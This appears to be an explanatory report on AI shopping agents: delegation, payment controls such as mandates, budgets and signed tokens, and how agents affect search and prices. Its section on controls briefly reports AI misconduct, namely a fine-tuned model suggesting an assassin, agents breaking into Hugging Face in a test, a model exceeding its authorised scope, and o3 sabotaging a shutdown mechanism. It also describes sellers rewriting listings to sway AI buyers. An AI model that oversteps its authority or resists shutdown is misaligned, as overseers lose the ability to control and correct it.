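# How an economy coordinates when AI agents make its decisions

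## What it means to delegate an economic decision to an AI system

An economy works only if a great many separate decisions fit together. A factory decides to make televisions, a shop decides how many to stock, and a household decides to buy one. Economists call the process that fits these decisions together *coordination*. Until now, people have made nearly all of these decisions, with help from software in a few narrow fields such as share trading and airline pricing.

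AI agents are beginning to make some economic decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment card, with little direction at each step. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, which used a browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, in January 2025. By the end of 2026, shoppers could choose among several agents that could pick a product and pay for it. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) doubt that economists can simply replace people with AI in their existing models. One of their reasons is that small differences in behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another.

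### One television, bought twice

Suppose a woman's television breaks in the middle of November. At first she knows little more than the size she wants. In the first shop she learns that some sets cannot properly show the format of her family videos, and her son reminds her about his games console, so her list of requirements grows. Her brother recommends a brand. She has no fixed budget until she sees what $500 and $700 buy. She considers waiting for Black Friday, which is ten days away. After the third shop she stops, partly because she has found a decent set and partly because she is tired.

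Suppose that she tells an AI agent that the household needs a new television and that her brother likes a certain brand, and leaves the rest to it. She hasn't told it most of what it needs to know to choose one. In November 2026 Visa, the payments company, published a test of almost exactly this case. The customer mentions a relative's favourite brand and a membership with a supplier, and the agent has to ask about the budget, video format and gaming needs. A run passed only if the agent uncovered every requirement and then bought correctly, or bought nothing when nothing fitted. Across 22 models and 15 shopping tasks, 57.2% of runs passed, and the best models reached 82.2%. Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase, which is nearly a quarter of all runs. Some of those purchases might have pleased the customer anyway, since Visa also failed agents that bought before asking enough.

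A person can ask a relative or walk to another shop, but an AI agent can consult only the sites that let it in. Retailers therefore partly decide where it looks. Over the Black Friday period, the advertising agency Dentsu gave a credit card to two consumer agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot, and sent them shopping at four large American retailers, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests, and another let through three of nearly 150.

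Dentsu set a price cap for each category and left the timing to the agents. Muse waited until Black Friday and paid $14.32 more than it would have paid midweek, a mistake many people also make. More surprisingly, the agents considered few brands, even though searching takes them little effort and they don't tire as people do. On eight of the ten errands for which Dentsu named no brand, Muse considered only one, and Dot averaged fewer than two. This evidence is anecdotal, since it covers only two agents and 22 orders, but it shows that delegating a search doesn't guarantee a wider one.

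### Principals, agents and the cost of using a market

In economics, a *principal* is the person, firm or public body for whom an agent acts. This use of "agent" is much older than AI and covers estate agents and company managers. *Delegation* means giving an agent the authority to make a decision, not only to advise on it.

Her instruction about the television was short. A longer one would have covered more cases but not all of them, because nobody can rank in advance every television that might be on sale next week. Hadfield and Koh compare such instructions to an *incomplete contract*, an agreement that does not say what to do in every situation that may arise. The agent has to fill the gaps, and it may fill them differently than she would have.

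People delegate mostly to reduce *transaction costs*, which are the costs of using a market: finding a partner, learning prices, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps it. Her afternoon in the shops was one such cost, and an agent could spare her most of it. But *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) points out that AI can save search time while adding other costs, such as model errors and the work of auditing what the system did. Dentsu ran into some of these. Dot sent the agency's technology chief more than 100 messages in a week, and the bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, which staff had to clear by hand. Delegation is worthwhile if it lowers the total of the old and new costs, and it is not obvious that it does for a television.

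### Prices, instructions and law

The factory made the woman's television even though she never contacted the factory. Economies coordinate this in three ways, and her purchase relied on all three.

In markets, prices coordinate people's decisions. If display panels become scarce, televisions cost more, and a shopper buys a smaller set without needing to know why. Friedrich Hayek argued that prices coordinate knowledge scattered among many people in this way. Inside an organisation, people mostly follow instructions instead. A manager at a retailer tells the warehouse to send forty sets to a branch, and the branches do not bid against each other for them. Ronald Coase argued that firms exist partly because using the price mechanism is costly. Law and public decisions settle other matters, such as whether the shopper can return a faulty set, what safety standard it has to meet, and how much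 tax she pays on it.

AI agents can enter at any of these points, and their mistakes would have different consequences at each. An agent that buys the wrong television harms one household and adds a little misleading demand to the market. If an agent sends forty sets to the wrong branch, no price signals the error, so a person has to notice it. And if a public body's agent wrongly refuses someone a benefit, she usually cannot turn to another provider.

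### Where advice ends

A shopper delegates a decision to an AI agent when the agent chooses and pays for a television, rather than just listing five options. Sellers make the same distinction. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* reports that Gap and Coach let AI agents browse their catalogues but not complete a purchase. Retailers' own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, also leave the final approval to the customer.

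In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person has delegated a decision. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay, on 13 November 2026. According to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*, the user checks the product, the amount and the card before every transaction and then confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. Formally, the user has delegated nothing. But if the agent chose the requirements, the shops and when to stop looking, and then presented a single television for approval, the user kept the final say while the agent did most of the deciding. A definition of delegation that counts only purchases nobody reviewed will therefore understate the number of decisions that have moved to AI, while one that counts every purchase AI influenced will badly overstate it.

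What an owner delegates also depends on the kind of system. Programs have set prices and traded shares for years, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence from Germany's retail petrol market, where algorithmic pricing began in 2017. A program that sets petrol prices does only that job, so its owner can say beforehand what it is able to do. A *general-purpose AI system* can take on many kinds of task from instructions in ordinary language. Hadfield and Koh give the example of telling a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The system would have to find suppliers, write advertisements, set prices and strike deals.

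The two kinds also differ in their objectives. The designer of a pricing program typically gives it a target, such as profit. Developers train the language models inside today's agents to predict the next word in a text, then adjust them towards answers that human raters score highly or that fit written principles. Hadfield and Koh conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite experiments in which language models chose much as textbook economic agents would, but also research that questions whether the models' preferences are stable. Much of what economists know about algorithms in markets comes from the single-task programs, and because of this difference it may not apply to agents built on language models.

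### How far delegation had gone by December 2026

Delegation of economic decisions to AI systems had not gone far among consumers, though it was growing quickly. Almost every published figure comes from a company with something to sell in this market, so it matters who produced each figure and what it counts.

Accertify, which sells fraud prevention, found that AI agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers it examined around Black Friday but made well under 1% of all purchases, according to the Turkish news site Coin-Turk. Forter, also a fraud-prevention company, counted 115 times as many agent orders in its network between Thanksgiving and the following Sunday as a year earlier. Both findings can be true, because Forter's multiple doesn't include the number of orders a year earlier, and a 115-fold rise from a very small number can still be a small number.

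Stripe, a payments company whose Link wallet lets agents pay, also reported growth without giving totals. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that daily agent spending through the wallet rose almost 80-fold between early September and mid-November. On Black Friday this spending was 95% higher than on the Friday before, while all American online retail spending more than tripled, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe. The comparison is slightly skewed against the agents, since travel made up over 40% of their spending in mid-November and Black Friday is mainly an event for goods. Uber did report a total, which is rare. Agents placed about 500 of its roughly 320 million rides and orders in the last week of October, or one in 640,000.

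Much larger numbers are in circulation, and they measure something else. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global online sales during the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. That is about a fifth of sales, against Accertify's "well under 1%" of purchases. The samples differ, but most of the gap is surely the gap between advice and delegation. Salesforce's own head of shopper research told a Californian television station, in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, that one in five shoppers now starts a search in an AI tool and that only about 8% have ever had an agent buy something for them. (Coin-Turk credits an 8% figure to Accertify, so there may be one survey here and not two.)

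Surveys of what people would accept give answers that depend heavily on the wording:

| Who asked | What the company sells | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Payments | Comfortable with an agent comparing prices | 58% |
| Visa | Payments | Comfortable with an agent completing a purchase | 38% |
| Okta | Identity and login software | Likely to let an agent buy without review | 31% |
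| Visa | Payments | Trust generative AI to handle payments | 23% |
| Riskified | Fraud prevention | Comfortable with an agent spending autonomously, even with permission | 16% |

The 58% and 38% come from a Visa study summarised in the trade magazine Chain Store Age. Okta's figure comes from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), and Riskified's, which covers consumers worldwide, comes from The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*. The 23% comes from a Harris Poll survey of 2,065 American adults in May 2026, and Wahba (2026) repeated it in Fortune in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Forestell (2026), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, published that result for the company in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?* and added that trust rises to 61% when Visa secures the transaction. The 61% is a survey result, but it also advertises Visa's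 service. The general pattern still looks sound because companies with different products find it. People become less willing to use an agent as the task moves from comparing products to paying for them, and less willing still when nobody reviews the payment.

Forestell also writes that the vast majority of deployments so far have kept a human in the loop. The order counts reported in the press do not separate purchases that a person approved from those that an agent completed alone, so the share of strictly delegated purchases must be even smaller than the shares above. Forestell expects businesses to delegate sooner than households, in work such as procurement and invoicing, where the parties already know each other and have rules in place.

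In its base case, the research firm EMARKETER forecasts that "AI-driven" sales will grow from 3.2% of American online retail in 2026 to 15.8% in 2030 (Canaves, 2026, *US Ecommerce 2026*). A sale can count as AI-driven even if an agent didn't make it. In the base case, users still direct their purchases (EMARKETER, 2026). The firm treats agents handling the whole purchase as a separate scenario, which assumes that today's barriers of trust and standards ease.

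### Field data, experiments and models

All the data in the last few paragraphs comes from real shops and real people. It includes how many orders agents placed, but not whether the woman got the television she would have wanted, because nobody outside her household knows which one that was.

Experiments get round this by using invented customers. Visa wrote the hidden requirements itself, so it could mark each run right or wrong. But the test was less realistic because it stopped before checkout and payment, which Visa plans to add. Other researchers simulate whole markets and run pricing or bargaining programs in them. Most of the evidence on how agents behave towards one another comes from these simulations, and its reliability depends on how closely the simulated markets resemble real ones.

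Formal models work out what follows from stated assumptions rather than from observation. Hadfield and Koh give an example: if every buyer is small relative to the market, and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want, even if individual households fare badly. If many agents lean the same way, say towards one marketplace, prices may stop doing so. The model doesn't establish which case is real, but it shows the need to measure whether agents' mistakes lean the same way. A pass rate of 57.2% doesn't provide that information.

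## How people and firms keep control of the agents that act for them

An AI agent can buy the wrong television because the customer never mentioned her old family videos, or because she mentioned them and the agent misunderstood. The agent could have prevented the first mistake by asking a good question. To catch the second, somebody has to check what the agent is about to buy. Several of the controls companies now offer only limit how much a mistake can cost.

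### Why an agent's choices depart from its principal's wishes

Economists studied incomplete instructions long before AI, because employers face them in every contract they sign. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applied that work to AI systems. People leave gaps in contracts because they fail to foresee a situation, because a clause covering it would cost more to write than it is worth, or because no court could check whether anyone complied. Someone who writes an objective for an AI system faces the same difficulties.

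Their example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, where a vase that nobody mentioned stands in the way. A human worker would walk round it even though her employment contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gaps in the contract. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so knocking over the vase doesn't reduce it. Today's agents learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and most of them would probably go round the vase, but they lack knowledge of the particular household.

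*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives two reasons an agent may fail to do what its principal wants. The principal cannot state every preference ("articulation limits"), and the agent can misread what the principal did state or make something up ("synthesis limits"). In the usual principal-agent problem in economics, by contrast, everyone knows what the principal wants, and the difficulty is to stop a self-interested agent from shirking. A commission may stop the shirking, but the agent can still buy the wrong television because of either limit.

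The Visa test falls between the two limits. Its invented customers had an answer ready for every question, so an agent mainly had to ask. Economists and computer scientists call the process of drawing out what a person wants *preference elicitation*. Real shoppers are harder to question because they work out some of their answers only as they shop.

Better instructions and better questions won't help if the agent's training has given it aims that nobody chose. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to put security flaws into code. The model then suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which the original model did not do. More serious cases followed in 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Reuters reported in September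 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Although these cases did not involve shopping agents, they are a reason to want some controls that still work when an agent ignores its instructions.

### Selling a house and buying one

How much an agent needs to know about its user's preferences depends on the task. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so her agent has to learn how much money she would give up to sell a month sooner. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the neighbours, the layout, the age of the building, its resale value and dozens of other things. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect people to adopt agents sooner for decisions that involve few separate considerations.

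Liang (2025) built a mathematical model in which people look for a partner, who could be a spouse or an employer. Each person has a number of traits and an "AI clone" that copies those traits slightly wrong. A person can either send the clone to search an infinite pool of other clones or meet a few people in person and choose the best match. Hadfield and Koh report that once the number of traits is large enough, a person does better by meeting just two people than by sending a clone to search the infinite pool.

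This sounds wrong at first, because a larger pool ought to contain a better match. It does contain a clone that fits almost perfectly. But that is a fit between two copies, and the people behind them still differ wherever the copies are inaccurate. Searching more clones can't remove this difference. Small errors also build up: a clone that is off by 0.1 on each of 100 traits is a full unit away from its owner, since the overall distance is 0.1 times the square root of 100. (Strangers are further apart too when there are more traits, so this sum only illustrates how errors accumulate. The comparison with two meetings needs the full model.)

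The model compares matching done entirely by AI clones, before the people meet, with matching that uses no clones. Most people would want an arrangement the model leaves out, in which an agent draws up a shortlist of ten people for them to meet. Hadfield and Koh note that Liang was mainly interested in an upper limit on how well an AI system can stand in for a person. Choosing a television also differs from choosing a husband, because fewer traits matter and the television can be returned.

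In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first where preferences are simple, but their list of early markets includes home buying, dating and job search, where preferences are complex. They chose those markets because searching is laborious and people already pay intermediaries to do it. Both predictions can hold if agents do the searching and people make the final choice, as Liang's result also suggests.

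### Mandates and budgets

According to Fortune (2026), banks and retailers particularly worry that the customer will overspend, that the agent will buy the wrong item, or that the customer will deny authorising the purchase. No single control deals with all three problems.

A principal usually starts with a written *mandate*, which states what the agent may do. For the television, the mandate might allow one set of about 55 inches, from either of two named shops, before Saturday. A payment company can enforce the shops and the date without the agent's help by declining any charge that breaks those terms. It can't enforce "something my brother would approve of", so the customer depends on the agent's judgement for that. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, most of the controls they planned were ones a payment company can enforce. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments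 infrastructure* (2026) lists spending caps, merchant restrictions and rules on when a purchase needs approval.

A budget limits the loss from a mistake whatever the cause, even if the agent disregards its mandate. Firms have long controlled their staff's spending this way. An employee can buy a keyboard with a company card but needs a manager's signature to buy a server. Firms could limit their agents' spending in the same way, since Visa and OpenAI also envision agents that pay invoices and coding agents that buy computing power.

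The wording of a budget affects how well it controls an agent's spending. If a $100 limit applies to each purchase, an agent can make ten purchases of $90 and spend $900 without breaking it. A monthly limit prevents this, but may also stop the agent from buying something the household needs at the end of the month. Neither limit controls quality, so an agent with a $500 budget could still buy a $480 television that can't play the family's videos.

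### Approval and the payment token

ChatGPT Wallet relies mainly on approval. It works through dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents. When it launched in November 2026, only American ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents it as the first wallet that both hides the card from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase.

The customer adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet once. After she approves a purchase, the card network issues a *payment token*, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). The shop charges the token, and the payment is billed to the real card. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number, so neither can leak it. Each approval also creates a record of what the customer authorised,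 according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

The token protects her card but does not improve the choice of television. That depends on her checking the agent's pick before she approves it. She may notice a wrong size or an absurd price, but she is less likely to notice that the television does not support a video format, especially if she never knew that formats mattered.

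Her approval doesn't guarantee the sale either. Banks and card networks still assess each payment, and a shop's fraud filter may decline or cancel a purchase she has just confirmed with her fingerprint. Shops spent years tuning these filters to stop automated checkouts, as Help Net Security points out, and now have to distinguish the agents they want from other bots.

The Wallet that OpenAI released was more cautious than its plan of five months earlier, which anticipated agents paying without a manual checkout each time. CNA's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* reports that OpenAI still expects users to eventually be able to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time. The budget would then provide much of the control that approval provides now.

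### Separate accounts, logs and revocation

Walmart already lets customers choose whether to approve an AI agent's purchases or give the agent a budget. It announced this feature, called Agent Profiles, on 21 October 2026 in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, and began to introduce it the following month. Each agent gets its own profile inside the customer's account. By default the customer approves every purchase, but she can let the agent buy on its own up to a limit. Walmart gave $50, $100 and $200 as examples. It compared the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

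An agent with a profile still has less freedom than a relative with a spare card. It can't add or change a payment method, and Walmart may ask for approval even when a purchase is within the limit, as etailment's *Walmart* (2026) reports. Whether an agent can buy without approval also depends on how it connects to the shop. Meta's Muse gained access in late November through an invitation-only test version of Walmart's Agent Gateway, a direct connection for agents. An agent that connects any other way needs a person's approval for every purchase.

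Walmart's example limits are low for some of the purchases it suggests. Its November announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026), invites customers to ask Muse for "a Black Friday TV deal under $500". With a limit of $200, the agent could buy batteries and detergent without asking, but it would need the customer's approval for a $450 television. That seems sensible for most households.

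A separate profile also lets the customer see which purchases her agent made. Until now, an agent signed in with the customer's own account. Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* quotes Walmart as saying that, as a result, "all purchases – whether made by the customer or the agent – appear together". Neither the customer nor the shop can then tell whether she or the agent ordered the wrong cable. That affects who bears the loss, which the section on liability discusses. It also affects supervision, because a customer who sees that her agent keeps choosing the wrong cables can change its instructions or lower its limit.

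A log of purchases doesn't include the products the agent passed over. When Muse shops at Walmart, Walmart finds the products that match the request and Muse chooses among them. Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* points out that Walmart hasn't disclosed how many products it sends back or how it ranks them. So a customer can check that Muse bought a television for $450, but can't easily check whether a better one was available for $400.

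The last control is *revocation*, or withdrawing the agent's authority. Walmart's customers can delete a profile at any time, and Walmart can block an agent that breaks its rules, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. It matters whether the agent can interfere. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Deleting a Walmart profile requires no cooperation from the agent, because Walmart stops taking its orders. Revocation doesn't undo earlier purchases, though the usual right of return applies to them.

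### How a signed payment mandate works

A record settles a dispute only if the other side believes it. If a shopper denies that she approved a $480 television, the bank may not want to take the word of the company that made her agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard published in September 2025, addresses this with digital signatures. A computer produces a signature from a document and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

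In AP2, these signed documents are called "mandates." Suppose the shopper is at her phone. Her agent passes her request to a shop, and the shop returns a cart with the exact television and price, signed to commit the shop to the offer. She reads and approves the cart, and her device adds her signature. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an AI agent took part and whether she was present.

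If a shopper wants her agent to buy while she sleeps, she signs an intent mandate beforehand. It contains her request in words and conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry time. The agent can then accept an offer that meets the conditions without asking her again. The shop and the bank can check the price and the time against what she signed.

These signatures are good evidence of whether the customer authorised the purchase, which is the third of the banks' worries. They help much less with the second, that the wrong item was bought. A signed cart shows that she approved one particular television. But an intent mandate may ask for "a good television for the living room", and her signature on it proves only that she wrote the request, without making it any more specific.

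### Who should decide last

All of these approval systems give a person the final say. The unstated assumption is that she will correct more mistakes than she introduces.

Zhong (2025) studied decisions that pass through several deciders in turn, each of whom can correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. His rule is to order the deciders by the ratio of errors corrected to errors introduced, with the highest ratio last. Suppose a decider corrects a wrong choice with probability *c* and makes a right one wrong with probability *n*. If a share *w* of choices is wrong beforehand, the share wrong afterwards is *w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*n*. Applying this formula to two deciders, A and B, in both orders shows that A should go first exactly when *c*/*n* is lower for A than for B, whatever the value of *w*.

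Suppose an agent and a shopper each review the purchases that a shop's website suggests, one after the other. The agent corrects 80% of the wrong choices and changes 10% of the right ones to wrong ones, a ratio of 8. A careful shopper corrects 50% and spoils 2%, a ratio of 25. The reviewer with the higher ratio should decide last, so the careful shopper should have the final decision even though the agent corrects more errors. A hurried shopper who corrects 10% and spoils 2% has a ratio of 5, so the agent should decide last.

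| Who decides | Wrong purchases with a careful shopper | Wrong purchases with a hurried shopper |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| The agent, then the shopper | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| The shopper, then the agent | 12.1 | 13.7 |

The figures are invented, but they show how easily review can fail. When the hurried shopper makes the final decision, the result is slightly worse than if nobody had reviewed the agent's choices. A shopper who approves everything without reading leaves the 14 errors in place, introduces no new ones, and adds a delay.

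Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found something similar in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes with the help of an AI system's predictions. Letting the AI make every judgment produced more accurate answers than people and AI together. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. This drop in effort is a problem for the simple form of Zhong's rule, which treats each decider's error rates as fixed. The careful shopper in the table may become the hurried one once she has a competent agent. The best arrangement the researchers identified still used people, who decided the cases in which the AI was uncertain and left the rest to it.

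An AI system can be better at fact-checking than any of the people involved, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on who checks it. The right choice of television, however, depends on the customer's own wishes, which often only she knows, so an AI system's skill at fact-checking doesn't justify handing over the final decision too. The case for full delegation is stronger where outsiders can check the answer, such as whether an invoice matches an order.

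A person may also notice things that agents miss. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which nine AI models shopped from the same six shelves, each containing an obviously fake deal with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of normal. The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time when it was anywhere else. The test didn't include people, so it can't show that they would do better, but a shopper who reads the approval screen could catch this mistake in a few seconds.

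A fingerprint proves that the person approving a request was present, but not that she read it, and it is probably weaker evidence that she did as the requests multiply. Dentsu's technology chief can hardly have studied every message that Dot sent. A system that asks for approval of everything may well get less real supervision than one that asks rarely.

Review also takes time. In the table, the careful shopper prevents 5.3 wrong purchases in 100. If she spends two minutes reviewing each purchase, that is 200 minutes, or about 38 minutes for every mistake she prevents. Most people would spend that long to avoid a bad television, but few would to avoid the wrong batteries. Shahidi and colleagues write that people will sometimes accept a slightly worse decision in exchange for much less effort.

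A spending limit like Walmart's is a rough way to act on this. It saves the customer's attention for expensive purchases, but some cheap ones deserve attention too, since an $8 medicine may be the wrong one. Shahidi and colleagues would like agents to learn for themselves when to act and when to defer to their principals. An agent that could do this would ask about the medicine and not about a $60 order of detergent. It would also have to recognise when it was likely to be wrong, and the mistaken purchases in Visa's test suggest that current agents often don't.

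Firms have the same problem on a larger scale. An agent that runs a shop, like the one in Anthropic's Project Vend (see the section on firms), makes too many small decisions for a manager to approve each one. She could set a budget, approve unusual orders herself and check a random sample of the rest. Unlike approval requests, a representative sample would also let her estimate how often the agent is wrong on the decisions she doesn't check.

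## What AI buyers do to search, demand and prices

Looking for a better price takes time, so most shoppers stop early, which lets shops charge a little more. An AI agent can keep looking in a way that takes almost none of the shopper's time. If millions of households use agents, prices may change even for people who don't.

### How cheaper search changes a market

Suppose a shop pays $400 for a television that other shops sell for $450, and 100 people come in wanting one. Sixty of them never check another shop. At $500 the shop sells only to those 60 and earns a profit of $6,000. At $450 it would sell to all 100 but earn only $5,000, so it charges $500.

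Now suppose that 30 of the 60 get agents that compare prices. At $500 the shop keeps only 30 customers and earns $3,000, so it does better by matching the other shops' $450. Its customers have become more sensitive to price, because charging the extra $50 now loses it 70 of them instead of 40. The 30 people who still never check also pay $450 because of other people's agents. With these invented numbers, the shop gives up its higher price once more than half of its customers compare prices.

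Firms also profit from customers who choose badly and then stay. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of phone contracts, where many people sign up for a plan that doesn't fit their usage. An agent that knew a customer's usage could pick a better plan, and the firm would lose that profit. Banks that pay loyal savers little interest may face the same problem (see the section on financial markets). Over time, Shahidi and colleagues also expect producers to get a clearer picture of what people want, because clever marketing would create less of the demand they see.

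### Why prices may stay high

The internet largely didn't bring different shops' prices together, although many economists had expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so searching still meant giving up a lot. If that is the reason, agents might bring prices together, since they search using computing power instead of a person's time. But some of the other forces they describe would hinder agents too.

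Sellers can make prices hard to compare. A shop might advertise the television at $430 and add $45 for delivery at checkout, or sell it under a model number that no other shop uses. Shahidi and colleagues think firms may respond to better agents with more elaborate tricks of this kind. But an agent can read the small print faster than a person can, so it isn't clear whether buyers or sellers would benefit.

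Better matching can also raise prices. If an agent finds the one TV set that plays the family's old videos, the family will pay more for it than for one that roughly meets its needs, so the maker can charge more.

AI agents can also cause congestion. Suppose 100 people each apply for 10 of 100 vacancies, so that each employer reads 10 applications on average. If agents write the cover letters for free, everyone may as well apply for all 100. Each employer then has 100 applications to read, but there are no more jobs. Employers must either spend ten times as long reading or read less carefully and perhaps hire the wrong person. Nearly everyone is worse off, even though each applicant made a sensible decision.

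Shops face a milder version of this when thousands of agents request prices and few of them buy. Shahidi and colleagues describe one remedy, "pay-per-crawl", a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that lets a website charge agents for visiting it. The charge discourages pointless requests but brings back some of the search cost that agents were supposed to remove.

Prices could rise even if agents made no mistakes. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) modelled a market with three products, of high, medium and basic quality. A platform sells two and another seller offers the third. Without AI, shoppers compare only the platform's two products and give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An AI assistant chooses from all three products and shows each shopper the two that suit her best.

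If the platform sells the best and the basic product, the assistant causes both prices to fall, because it makes the middling product a close rival to each. If the platform sells the best and the middling product, both prices can rise. The maker of the middling product has to charge everyone the same price, but the assistant shows it to richer customers beside the best product and to thriftier customers beside the basic one. A price cut to attract thriftier customers would also apply to richer ones, so the maker may decide against it.

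In the model, some shoppers end up worse off even though the assistant ranks the products correctly and their favourite becomes cheaper. The assistant shows a middling product next to the good one, and the shopper focuses on the price gap, switches, and loses more in quality than she saves. An agent that chooses for her avoids this mistake, but it also gives quality its full weight, which can let the maker of the best product charge more. These results assume that the AI knows exactly how much each person will pay for quality, which no real agent does.

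### Which products agents pick

In the shop example, the agents notice a cheaper television and buy it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested whether real models do this. They built a mock shopping site that showed eight products, taken from Amazon listings, in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The agent had to pick one product for "a typical person". Because the changes were random, comparing the agents' picks across versions shows which changes affected their choices.

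The table gives the estimated effect of three changes on a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Adding an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raising the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A label saying that only a few were left had little or a slightly negative effect. Sabbah and Acar similarly reported in Harvard Business Review in 2026 that star ratings affected agents' choices consistently, while scarcity cues and coupons did not.

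The agents responded to price less strongly than the theory might suggest. A 1% higher price reduced a product's sales by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, close to estimates for human shoppers. This doesn't refute the argument about search, because all eight products were already on the page and the agents didn't have to search. It does suggest that agents will make demand more price-sensitive mainly by comparing more offers, rather than by giving price more weight. The agents became much more sensitive to price when the researchers told them to prioritise it.

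Agents also missed small savings, so a shop can't count on them to respond to a $5 price cut. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it about a quarter of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 more than 63% of the time. Newer models did better, but GPT-4.1 still failed in about 9% of tests with a small discount.

A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the AI buyers chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller that moved up from the bottom row could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could raise its price by only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect, as did replacing the web page with a plain list of product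 data.

Sellers can exploit such habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite individual products' descriptions to appeal to the agents without inventing features. The rewrites raised a product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of them made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

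The tests had no human participants and no product pages to click through, and the models are now old. Good evidence on newer models is scarce. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) again found that agents disproportionately chose the product listed first. Being listed first offset a price difference of at most 3.2% for models whose choices responded to price, but more than 80% for two models whose choices largely did not. Several of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were already old when the paper came out in October 2026. The nine models in the fake-deal test described earlier were also nearly twice as likely to buy the fake when it came first. Favoring the first product therefore seems common, but the size of the effect varies so much that the 2025 figures are a poor guide to any given agent on sale today.

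### Agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a project run mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent had to find suitable restaurants, ask what they offered, and pay for one of their proposals.

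The researchers measured each customer's gain as *V* × *F* − *P*. *V* is the value to her of an order that meets all her requirements, which they set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets them all and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. If a customer required live music and her agent bought the right food at a restaurant without it, she lost the full price.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading models still beat a rule of buying the cheapest matching menu without asking about anything else.

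Longer lists of search results made customers worse off. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Dentsu's agents similarly considered few options, mostly a single brand.

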